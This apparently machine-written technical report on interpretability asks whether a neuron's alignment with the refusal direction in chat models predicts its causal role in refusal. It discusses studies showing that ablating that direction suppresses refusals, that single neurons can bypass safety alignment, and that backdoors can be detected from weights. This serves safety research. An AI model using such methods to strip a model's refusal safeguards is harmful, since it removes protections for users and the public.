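# Does a neuron's weight alignment with the refusal direction predict its causal role in refusal?

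## Neurons, the residual stream and the refusal direction

Companies train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. The training changes the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open model. Since 2024, many researchers have studied refusal through the "refusal direction", a direction in the space of the model's internal states that influences whether the model declines. Each of the network's neurons pushes the internal state along its own fixed direction, and some of these directions point partly the same way as the refusal direction. Testing whether this overlap predicts which neurons produce refusals requires measurement, and the right measurement depends on how the model builds up its internal state.

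### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a stored entry for that piece of text. It then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention block, whose heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network), which works on each token's vector separately. Each block computes an output from the current vector and adds it on. If x is a token's vector on entering a layer, then

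x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + MLP output

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result back. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

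Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can exactly split its state at any point into the parts that each component supplied. This split doesn't work for the response of later layers, because they apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically, so the individual coordinates have no special status. This is one reason researchers look for meaningful directions in the stream and pay little attention to single coordinates.

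### Neurons and write vectors

An MLP block first expands its input into a longer list of numbers, the hidden activations, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. An output matrix, the "down-projection", then turns this list back into a vector of the stream's size. A neuron is one entry in the hidden list, just before the output matrix. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, use this definition and write the block's output as a sum over neurons:

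MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, a single number that depends on the text, and wⱼ is its write vector, which stays fixed after training. On each token, the neuron can only add a multiple of wⱼ to the residual stream.

The activation comes from a formula with two factors. Most recent models use "gated" MLPs; *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as users of the commonest variant, SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set it out for a single neuron, which has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector u:

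a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is now the stream after a normalisation step that rescales it. Swish is a smooth curve that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones, with a shallow dip below zero in between. Suppose g · x = 2, so that Swish gives about 1.76. If u · x = 3, the activation is about 5.3. If u · x = −3, it is about −5.3, and the neuron now subtracts its write vector from the stream. Older MLPs with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, could never do this.

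So a neuron whose write vector points along the refusal direction pushes the state towards refusal on some tokens and away from it on others. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both u and the write vector doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, but it does reverse the sign of any overlap between the write vector and the refusal direction. A positive overlap therefore means that a gated neuron promotes refusal only if its activation is also positive on the prompts of interest, which can't be determined from the write vector alone.

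Feng and colleagues call the write vector a row of the output matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call it a column, although it is a row in the matrix shape they print. The difference depends on how the matrix is stored. Under either convention, the write vector is the row or column with as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions.

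Geva and colleagues studied how neurons promote the words a model is about to produce. They call the dot product of a neuron's write vector with a word's output embedding a "static score", which is the same for every input. They call the neuron's activation the "dynamic coefficient", which changes with the input. The neuron's effective push towards the word is the product of the two. The same split applies when the refusal direction replaces the word's embedding, and this report depends on it.

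In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the common, long-standing view that single neurons are the wrong unit of study because the concepts a network uses need not line up with them. They looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that could carry subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the parents") when they held every other component of the same type at its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which put neurons on a par with the learned features that researchers had adopted to replace them. Circuits made of hidden activations before the output matrix were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. They attribute this difference to the nonlinear function, which acts on each hidden entry separately and so gives those entries a special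 status that the residual stream's coordinates lack. Grammatical agreement is a much narrower behaviour than refusal, though, so the result may not carry over.

### The refusal direction

The idea of a refusal direction in its current form comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The calculation is simple. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same layer and the same token position each time, average within each set, and subtract:

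r = (mean state on harmful requests) − (mean state on harmless requests)

The subtraction cancels, on average, what the two sets have in common, and r points along the remaining difference. Each layer and token position gives a different vector, so the team compared the candidates by their effect on behaviour and kept one per model. Scaling r to length one gives the refusal direction.

Across 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the residual stream lowered the rate of refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. These interventions are stronger evidence that the direction affects refusal than a correlation would be, because many directions separate harmful from harmless prompts without influencing the answer.

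What the direction represents is less clear. A difference of means picks up anything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation. Later work often sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused with non-refused prompts in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then checks that adding and removing the direction has the expected effects. Researchers also dispute whether a single direction is enough, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) indicates.

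The 2024 finding concerns the refusal direction as a whole and leaves open which components produce it. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that previewed their paper, Arditi's team report that they first searched for individual neurons and attention heads that contribute to refusal. They found the rough outline of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, so they turned to directions. They also wrote that they did not fully understand how a model computes the refusal direction from a harmful request, or how the direction then turns into a refusal in words. Studying neurons' alignment with the refusal direction means returning to individual components now that the direction is known.

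### Alignment and contribution

A neuron's alignment score is the cosine similarity between its write vector and the refusal direction. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Once a researcher has chosen a refusal direction, the score depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

A neuron's causal contribution depends on the prompt the model is running on, and researchers commonly measure it in two ways. The neuron's direct contribution is the amount it adds along the refusal direction on a given prompt. Its total effect is the change in refusal when a researcher alters the neuron and lets all later computation respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared analogous measures for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on a test of factual recall, and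 found that the two disagreed in most layers.

Suppose we compute the alignment score of every neuron in a model with a refusal direction, then measure each neuron's contribution on a set of prompts that the model would normally refuse. Do neurons with high scores contribute more than other neurons, and reliably enough that we could use the score instead of the measurement? The definitions don't guarantee it. A neuron could have a write vector exactly along the refusal direction and an activation of zero on every harmful request, which would give it a perfect score and no direct contribution. Only experiments can show how common such neurons are in trained networks. Researchers already select neurons by this kind of score. For example, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched GPT-2 medium for toxicity-promoting neurons by the cosine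 similarity of their write vectors with a toxicity direction.

### Why a weights-only answer would be useful

The obvious advantage of scoring neurons by weight alignment is that it takes little compute. GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards, has 98,304 neurons (4,096 in each of 24 layers) and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Scoring every neuron takes about a hundred million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Switching off the neurons one at a time to find their total effects on 100 prompts would take nearly ten million runs of the model. This comparison somewhat overstates the score's advantage, because other methods also need far fewer runs. One ordinary run on a prompt gives every neuron's activation, and so its direct contribution, and the gradient method that Arora and colleagues use to estimate causal importance needs only one backward pass.

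The better argument for using weights is that any measurement on a running model covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply this argument to backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They argue that methods based on activations need data resembling the data that planted the behaviour, which an auditor does not have. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, adds that the weights determine what a model does on all inputs, including untested ones. A score with that coverage would help an auditor check whether later training had damaged a model's refusal mechanism. The alignment score still depends on some prompts, since the refusal direction comes from running the model on them. But the prompts are needed only to find the direction, and the score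 then covers every neuron, including any that the prompts never activated.

Early results on auditing from weights are mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan compared fine-tuned models with their base models and used the main directions of change in the weights to monitor the running model. They caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, with false alarms below 1%. When they took directions from a model's weights without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An alignment score is also computed without a base model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the frontier model Astra read the weights of small language models without running any code. It flagged a model poisoned during training in all 10 attempts, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7.

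Bulut's study is the most useful of these because it compares inspecting the weights with running the model. A script summarised how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a 270-million-parameter model, and a language model reviewed the summary for signs of a backdoor. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When given the results of twelve short runs instead, it flagged 46 of the 47, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was too large to be chance with LoRA adapters, which alter a model through small added matrices. The reviewer detected 41 of 48 of these backdoors from the runs and none from the weights.

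## What the alignment score measures and what counts as a high score

For a neuron with write vector w and a refusal direction r, the alignment score is

s = (w · r) / (‖w‖ ‖r‖)

where w · r is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖w‖ and ‖r‖ are the lengths of the vectors. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, use this formula to rank the neurons in one layer of each of seven models.

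Because the formula divides by both lengths, the score doesn't depend on the length of the write vector, although the neuron's direct contribution does. With r scaled to length one, that contribution is a‖w‖s, where a is the activation, so a write vector ten times as long contributes ten times as much at the same score and activation. The plain dot product includes the length, but the length means little without the activations that go with it. In a gated MLP, doubling a neuron's linear input vector and halving its write vector doubles the activation and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This rescaling halves the dot product but doesn't change the cosine.

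### The chance level

A cosine of 0.1 is small in three dimensions, but two random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never reach it. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between any vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and we can choose the first axis to lie along r. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared cosine has the same average, 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine with r averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, this standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random write vectors would score between −0.044 and 0.044.

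A layer has thousands of neurons, though, and researchers usually look at the highest scores. Among 6,144 random vectors, about 280 would fall outside that range. The best-aligned neuron should be compared with the largest absolute score that chance would produce in the whole layer, which is roughly

√(2 ln(2 d_ff) / d_model)

where d_ff is the number of neurons in the layer and d_model the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The formula comes from a bound on the tails of the normal distribution: the expected number of random scores beyond a cutoff c, in either direction, is at most 2 d_ff exp(−c² d_model / 2). Setting this to one and solving for c gives the expression above. For 6,144 neurons and 2,048 dimensions,

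√(2 ln(12,288) / 2,048) = √(18.83 / 2,048) ≈ 0.096

The approximation runs slightly high, and a more careful calculation gives about 0.087.

The number of neurons matters much less than the number of dimensions. Searching all the layers of a 28-layer model of this size, 172,032 neurons in total, only raises the figure from 0.096 to 0.112. A wider residual stream lowers it considerably:

| Dimensions | Neurons per layer | Standard deviation | Approximate chance maximum |
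| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 6,144 | 0.022 | 0.096 |
| 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| 5,120 | 27,648 | 0.014 | 0.065 |
| 8,192 | 28,672 | 0.011 | 0.052 |

In all seven models that Kazemi and colleagues examined, the top neuron scored between about 0.10 and 0.20, above the maximum expected by chance. A top score of 0.07 would be unremarkable in the smallest model but far above chance in the largest, so raw scores aren't comparable across models of different widths.

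### A significant score can still be small

Suppose the best-aligned neuron in the 2,048-dimensional model scores 0.2, which is nine standard deviations from zero. If the layer's 6,144 neurons had random weight vectors, the probability that any of them would score this high would be less than one in a quadrillion.

The square of the score gives the share of the write vector's squared length that lies along the refusal direction. For a score of 0.2 this is 4%. The other 96% is perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part of the vector is almost five times as long as the part along r. So whenever this neuron fires, most of what it adds to the residual stream has nothing to do with the refusal direction. (Superposition would produce overlaps like this even for neurons that mainly serve another purpose.)

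The p-value and the 4% measure different things. A tiny p-value is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the write vectors are random with respect to r. It doesn't show that the neuron is important, and in a wide enough model even a score of 0.08 has a tiny p-value.

A low score doesn't make a neuron unimportant either. If two write vectors have equal length, a neuron with a score of 0.03 and an activation of 10 adds more along r than one with a score of 0.2 and an activation of 1. Small scores can also add up. A list of the top-scoring neurons would leave out a hundred neurons with scores of 0.02, which are all within one standard deviation of zero. But if their activations are equal and their signs agree, together they add ten times as much along r as a single neuron with a score of 0.2.

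### What the random baseline assumes

The chance level above assumes that write vectors spread evenly over all directions, but we have no reason to expect that of trained vectors. Suppose that the write vectors in the 2,048-dimensional model lie almost entirely within 512 of the dimensions, and that r lies there too. The standard deviation is then 1/√512, or 0.044, and the chance maximum doubles to 0.19. A top score of 0.19 would be ordinary, even though it would look far above chance against the usual baseline. The assumption about r is plausible because r comes from a residual stream that the write vectors helped to build.

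On average, real write vectors seem to be closer to even than in this example. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 5,120 dimensions, Feng and colleagues found a mean absolute score of 0.012 over all neurons, compared with about 0.011 for random vectors. But we can infer little from the average about the extreme scores, which are the ones a search for aligned neurons picks out. The spread of scores also differed from layer to layer.

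They instead ranked neurons within each layer, and call a neuron strongly aligned if its absolute score reaches the 99.9th percentile of its layer. About 28 of a layer's 27,648 neurons reach that threshold. This compares each neuron with others that share the same uneven geometry, so it needs no assumption about random directions. But about 0.1% of neurons pass in every layer, including any layer that plays no part in refusal, so the percentile can't show that a layer has any neurons that matter for refusal. Showing that requires an outside comparison, such as whether neurons chosen for some other reason pass the threshold more often than random neurons from the same layers.

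Another useful check would be to score the same neurons against the difference of means for an unrelated contrast, such as requests in French and requests in German. If the top scores were just as high, the top scores for the refusal direction would have little to do with refusal and would reflect how write vectors relate to differences of means in general.

### Positive and negative scores

A score of −0.15 is as far from chance as 0.15. The chance maximum already allows for both signs, which is why 2 d_ff includes a factor of 2. Researchers often rank neurons by absolute value, which is reasonable for finding candidates because a gated neuron's activation can also be negative.

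The absolute score becomes misleading when researchers average it over a group of neurons. If half the group scores 0.15 and half −0.15, the mean absolute score is 0.15 and the group looks strongly aligned, but the neurons' contributions along r cancel if they all fire positively and equally. Feng and colleagues report that the groups they studied contain both positively and negatively aligned neurons, with a signed mean close to zero.

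One can correct the sign by checking how each neuron's activation changes. Feng and colleagues do this in a different analysis, to find which words each neuron promotes. They multiply the neuron's write vector by the sign of the difference in its activation between two kinds of passage. This gives the direction in which the neuron pushes when the text changes from one kind to the other. Without the correction, some neurons seemed to suppress words such as "test". With it, they turned out to promote those words, because their activations fell in the relevant passages. The same correction would work for refusal scores, but it requires running the model on prompts.

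### Neurons help to determine the direction

High-scoring neurons also tend to fire differently on harmful and harmless requests, partly because of how the refusal direction is calculated. This pattern alone therefore doesn't confirm that the score picks out neurons involved in refusal.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, a token's state at any layer is

x = e + A + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where e is the embedding and A the sum of the attention outputs so far. Write Δ for the average over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Since the write vectors are fixed, the difference of means is

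r = Δe + ΔA + Δa₁w₁ + Δa₂w₂ + …

Researchers usually read the state at a token of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each request. That token is the same on every prompt, so Δe is zero. A difference-of-means direction is partly a weighted sum of write vectors, where each neuron's weight is the difference in its average activation.

Now take one neuron k and call everything else in the sum q, so that r = Δaₖwₖ + q. Its alignment score is

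sₖ = (Δaₖ‖wₖ‖ + q · wₖ/‖wₖ‖) / ‖r‖

The first term is the neuron's alignment with its own contribution to r. Suppose the neuron's write vector has length 1, its activation is 2 higher on harmful requests, and r has length 10. The first term is then 0.2, so the neuron scores 0.2 even if the rest of r is perpendicular to its write vector. That is twice the chance maximum in the 2,048-dimensional model.

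The first term also automatically has the same sign as the change in the neuron's activation on harmful requests. If the activation is lower on harmful requests, the term is negative, and a negative score times a negative change gives a positive push along r. So this term always makes a neuron look as though it pushes towards refusal on harmful requests.

Kazemi and colleagues compare the neurons that rank highest by alignment with those chosen by a second method, which combines gradients with the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. They describe the two methods as "entirely independent" and treat it as additional evidence when both select the same neuron, as happened in two of their seven models. But the second method uses the same kind of activation difference that appears as Δaₖ in the formula above, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between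 truly independent methods would be. It still has some value because the gradients measure how sensitive refusal is to the neuron, which the cosine does not.

A neuron whose high score comes mostly from the first term does add to the difference between the two average states, but part of that difference may be irrelevant to refusal. For example, a neuron might respond to violent vocabulary, which is more common in the harmful set, even though no later layer uses its output. It would shift r towards its write vector and get a high score. Removing or adding r would still change refusal because of r's other components, so the usual tests of the direction wouldn't reveal that this neuron has no effect on refusal.

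The first term exists only for neurons that write to the stream before the point where the researcher reads it. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reads its directions from the input to each layer, before that layer's neurons have added anything. Feng and colleagues read theirs after the layer's MLP output has been added, so every neuron they score in that layer has helped to form the direction it is scored against. Reading the direction earlier would avoid this, as would subtracting Δaₖwₖ from r before scoring neuron k, though the subtraction requires running the model to measure Δaₖ. Collecting fresh prompts wouldn't help much, because a neuron that responds to harmful requests in one set will presumably respond to them in the next.

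### Which refusal direction?

So far we have assumed a fixed refusal direction r. In practice, a researcher can choose from many directions, and a neuron's score can change with the choice.

Measuring alignment requires first choosing the layer and token from which to compute the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues compute a difference of means at each of the last five tokens of the prompt in every layer, which gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers. Arditi and colleagues had chosen among such candidates by their effect on the model's answers. Siu and colleagues' method, COSMIC, uses the model's internal states instead. It selects the direction that, when added to the states for harmless requests, makes them most like the states for harmful ones, and that has the opposite effect when removed from the harmful ones. Both methods therefore select the candidate that works best as an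 intervention on the whole model, not one that identifies the neurons responsible for refusal. The best candidate can also depend on the intervention. For one of the three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues chose one layer and token for adding a direction and a different layer and token for removing it.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others were unrelated to harm: requests the model couldn't fulfil, requests that treated it as a person, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Each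 direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling noise may account for some of the spread. But most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, which should make them look more alike.

These differences are large for the alignment score. Suppose a neuron scores 0.2 against one direction, and a second direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. If the rest of the neuron's write vector is unrelated to either direction, its expected score against the second is 0.1, about the chance maximum in a 2,048-dimensional model. A neuron could therefore stand out when scored against a direction for crime-related refusals but not when scored against one for refusals in general.

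#### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients, rather than a difference of means, to search for refusal directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it stops the model refusing harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. Removing a difference-of-means direction lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With the optimised directions, that loss was about 40% smaller on average. This suggests that a difference of means contains something besides refusal, as expected from the derivation above.

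They then looked for sets of directions called "refusal cones". Each cone contains all combinations of several perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more, and every direction in it has the two properties. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably.

If refusal depends on a cone of directions, a single cosine can miss relevant neurons. A write vector along one edge of a three-dimensional cone scores 1 against that edge and 0 against the other two, even though all three directions influence refusal. One could instead measure how much of the write vector lies in the space the cone spans. This raises the chance level because a random vector has more dimensions to overlap with. With five of 2,048 dimensions, the typical overlap is √(5/2,048), or 0.049, compared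 with 0.022 for a single direction. The measure also discards the sign, which matters because the opposite of a refusal direction lies outside the cone.

Wollschläger and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with scores near zero. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, removed one of the two, and tracked the other on 128 harmful requests. Whichever one they removed, the state's overlap with the other fell in later layers. At a single layer, removing a direction can't change the state's component along a perpendicular one, so the effect must come from nonlinear processing between layers. They cite Park and colleagues, who had earlier warned against inferring causal independence from ordinary right angles. By the same logic, a neuron with a score of zero could still shift the state along r in later layers.

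They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if removing one leaves the state's overlap with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Removing more of them together had a larger effect in Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that they capture different parts of the mechanism. They acknowledge as a limitation that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers. They had also generated those answers with the help of the difference-of-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

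#### Harmfulness and refusal

Contrasting harmful and harmless requests can mix up the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the internal states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat template's closing text, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The first position seems to reflect harmfulness, and the second whether the model will refuse.

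A difference of means taken at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Reading the state a few tokens earlier can therefore give an almost unrelated direction and a different list of aligned neurons. A neuron that triggers refusal by detecting harm might score high against the harmfulness direction but close to zero against the refusal direction.

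Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another way to show that the two directions differ. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

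A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing. Zhao's team replied that the direction is named for its function, and that it may work shallowly, by promoting words that convey refusal. This weakens the evidence from harmless requests, because a direction that simply promotes "No" would leave the answer at "No" regardless of whether the model represented the request as harmful. The evidence from harmful requests is more convincing, because the correct answer there is "Certainly", which a direction representing harm should reinforce, but in Zhao and colleagues' account, adding the refusal direction changes it to "No".

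Zhao's team also report that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the clusters Joad's team found, since the most dissimilar refusals in their set weren't about safety. The variation in harmfulness may have a fairly simple structure, because *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) found that the directions for many kinds of harm span very few dimensions. More recent work, such as *HARC* (2026), still treats harmfulness and refusal as separable.

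#### Does the choice matter if the directions act alike?

However, the directions have much the same effect in practice, despite their differences. Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B on a test set designed so that the model would normally refuse half of the prompts. With any of the directions, it refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but weaker additions also gave broadly the same trade-off between the two rates. The style of the refusals did vary. For example, the direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced replies stressing that it wasn't human.

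They explain this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had some of its own. When the team rebuilt each refusal direction from its most relevant features, the rebuilt direction usually had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. On this view, the 11 directions are different mixtures of mostly the same features, so a neuron aligned with the shared core should score reasonably well against all of them.

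Removing the directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. In all three models, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals more broadly than removing any single-category direction.

Refusal directions that have exactly the same effect when added can still give a neuron very different scores. Suppose that refusal at some layer depends only on how far the state lies along a direction g, and that two measured refusal directions lie 30 degrees to either side of g. Adding either one raises refusal by the same amount. They are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5, a typical value for the 11 categories. A neuron whose write vector lies in the same plane at right angles to g has no effect on refusal,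 but it scores 0.5 against one direction and −0.5 against the other, both far above the chance level in magnitude.

In this example the two scores add up to zero, and in general their sum is proportional to the write vector's overlap with g. This is a reason to score neurons against several refusal directions, or against a mixture like the one that worked best in the removal tests, and to distrust any score that depends heavily on which direction the researcher picked.

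## The argument from alignment to causal importance

Feng and colleagues conclude from their alignment scores that the neurons they studied write partly along the refusal directions, which nearly restates the scores. Kazemi and colleagues go further and take the agreement between their two selection methods as evidence that such neurons are "structurally encoded mediators of safety behavior". That conclusion needs more premises, because a neuron can write along a direction without mediating anything.

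### Five premises

Suppose a neuron has a high alignment score with a refusal direction r. It follows that the neuron matters for refusal, and matters in the way the score suggests, if:

1. The chosen direction causally affects refusal.
2. The neuron's activation differs between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers.
3. What the neuron writes along the direction survives to the point where later layers read it.
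4. Nothing else cancels the neuron's contribution, or replaces it when the neuron is switched off.
5. The neuron's effect on refusal runs mainly through that direction.

**The direction affects refusal.** This is false if r separates refused from answered prompts without influencing the answer, and only partly true if r mixes a part that influences the answer with a part that doesn't. Such mixing seems to be common. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a difference of means with a probe (a linear classifier) as ways to find a direction that separates a model's refusals from its wrong answers. The difference of means also reflected the question's topic and how current its subject was, while the probe mainly reflected the tone and opening words of a refusal. A neuron that responds to topic could therefore align with the difference-of-means direction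 but not with the probe's.

**The activation differs.** This fails for a neuron that is inactive on all the relevant prompts, and for one that fires equally on all of them. A neuron with a constant activation of 3 pushes the model towards refusal by the same amount on every prompt. It can't explain why the model refuses one request and answers another, but switching it off might still change the response to some borderline requests. Whether it counts as important depends on what its activation is compared with. Arora and colleagues score neurons either by the difference in activation between a sentence and a matched counterpart, or by the activation itself, which is a comparison with zero. The constant neuron would score zero under the first method and possibly high under the second.

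**The contribution survives.** This premise can fail when a neuron fires before the last token of the request. The residual stream keeps whatever a neuron adds, but a neuron writes only to the stream of the token it is processing, and the model chooses the first word of its reply from the last token's stream. An earlier neuron firing affects that choice only if attention heads carry the information to the last token, and those heads may not read the part of the neuron's output that lies along r.

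Contributions also get diluted as the stream grows. Later layers read the stream after a normalisation step that divides it by its overall size, so a contribution's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports that the stream in Qwen3-8B has a typical length of about 58 at layer 9 and about 407 at layer 27. A contribution of length 1 is therefore about 1.7% of the stream's length at layer 9 and, if no later layer changes it, about 0.25% at layer 27.

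Some evidence suggests that contributions to the refusal direction persist through later layers. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, split the refusal direction into the parts that each attention and MLP block supplied. In two of their four models, a single attention block 7 to 10 layers before the reading point supplied more than many blocks closer to it, and they suggest that the layers in between largely preserve what it writes. The calculation alone can't establish this, because it uses only each block's own output. If a later block erased the contribution, the early block's figure would not change, and the erasure would appear as a negative figure for the later block. They do report negative figures for two MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B.

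**Nothing cancels or replaces it.** Suppose one neuron adds 1 along r and another always subtracts 1 on the same prompts. Together they contribute nothing, so neither helps to explain why the model refuses. Each still has a causal effect, because switching one off leaves the other unopposed. With replacement, the neuron does supply part of the push towards refusal, but when a researcher switches it off, later components make up the loss and the experiment shows little effect. Siu and colleagues warn that removing one component can make others compensate in ways that substantially change the removed component's apparent role.

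**The effect runs through r.** This premise may fail because most of a typical aligned neuron's write vector is perpendicular to r, and later layers may respond to that part too. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a compliant-persona direction that influences refusal even though its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The paper argues that this overlap is too small for simple cancellation along r to explain the persona's effect on refusal. If the premise fails for an aligned neuron, the neuron may still affect refusal, but its alignment score would predict this only by luck. The score would also miss unaligned neurons that affect refusal through directions other than r.

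These premises concern one neuron at a time. Ranking neurons by score also requires that the quantities the score omits be similar across neurons.

### The direct contribution

Recall that, with r scaled to length one, a neuron with activation a and write vector w adds

a(w · r) = a × ‖w‖ × s

along r, where s is the alignment score. The write vector is the same for every prompt, so the difference in contribution between refused and answered prompts is

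Δc = Δa × ‖w‖ × s

where Δa is the difference in average activation. The score is one of three factors.

Now take two neurons whose write vectors both have length 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment score | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Activation difference | 0.1 | 4 |
| Difference in direct contribution | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In a model with 2,048 dimensions, neuron A's score is nine standard deviations from zero and neuron B's is just over two. A search for aligned neurons would find A and miss B, even though B contributes ten times as much. B's score is a quarter of A's, but its activation difference is 40 times as large. In general, when two neurons' write vectors are equally long, the less aligned neuron contributes more whenever the ratio of the activation differences exceeds the ratio of the scores.

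How often this happens depends on how unevenly the two factors vary. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum:

log |Δc| = log |Δa| + log ‖w‖ + log |s|

If the scores are normally distributed around zero, one standard deviation of log |s| corresponds to a factor of about three. Suppose all write vectors have the same length and activation differences are independent of the scores. If activation differences also vary by a factor of three, the correlation between log |s| and log |Δc| is 0.71, so the score accounts for half of the variance in log |Δc|. If they vary by a factor of nine, the correlation is 0.45 and the score accounts for a fifth of the variance. Real activation differences are probably very uneven, since many neurons respond to only a few kinds of text.

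In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) use the same formula to measure how much each neuron's contribution along a toxicity direction changed during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The toxicity scores of the models' output fell by about half or more in all four models. The write vectors hardly changed, with a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new versions, and the team attributes the reduction to small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Alignment scores would therefore probably have changed little, despite the large change in behaviour.

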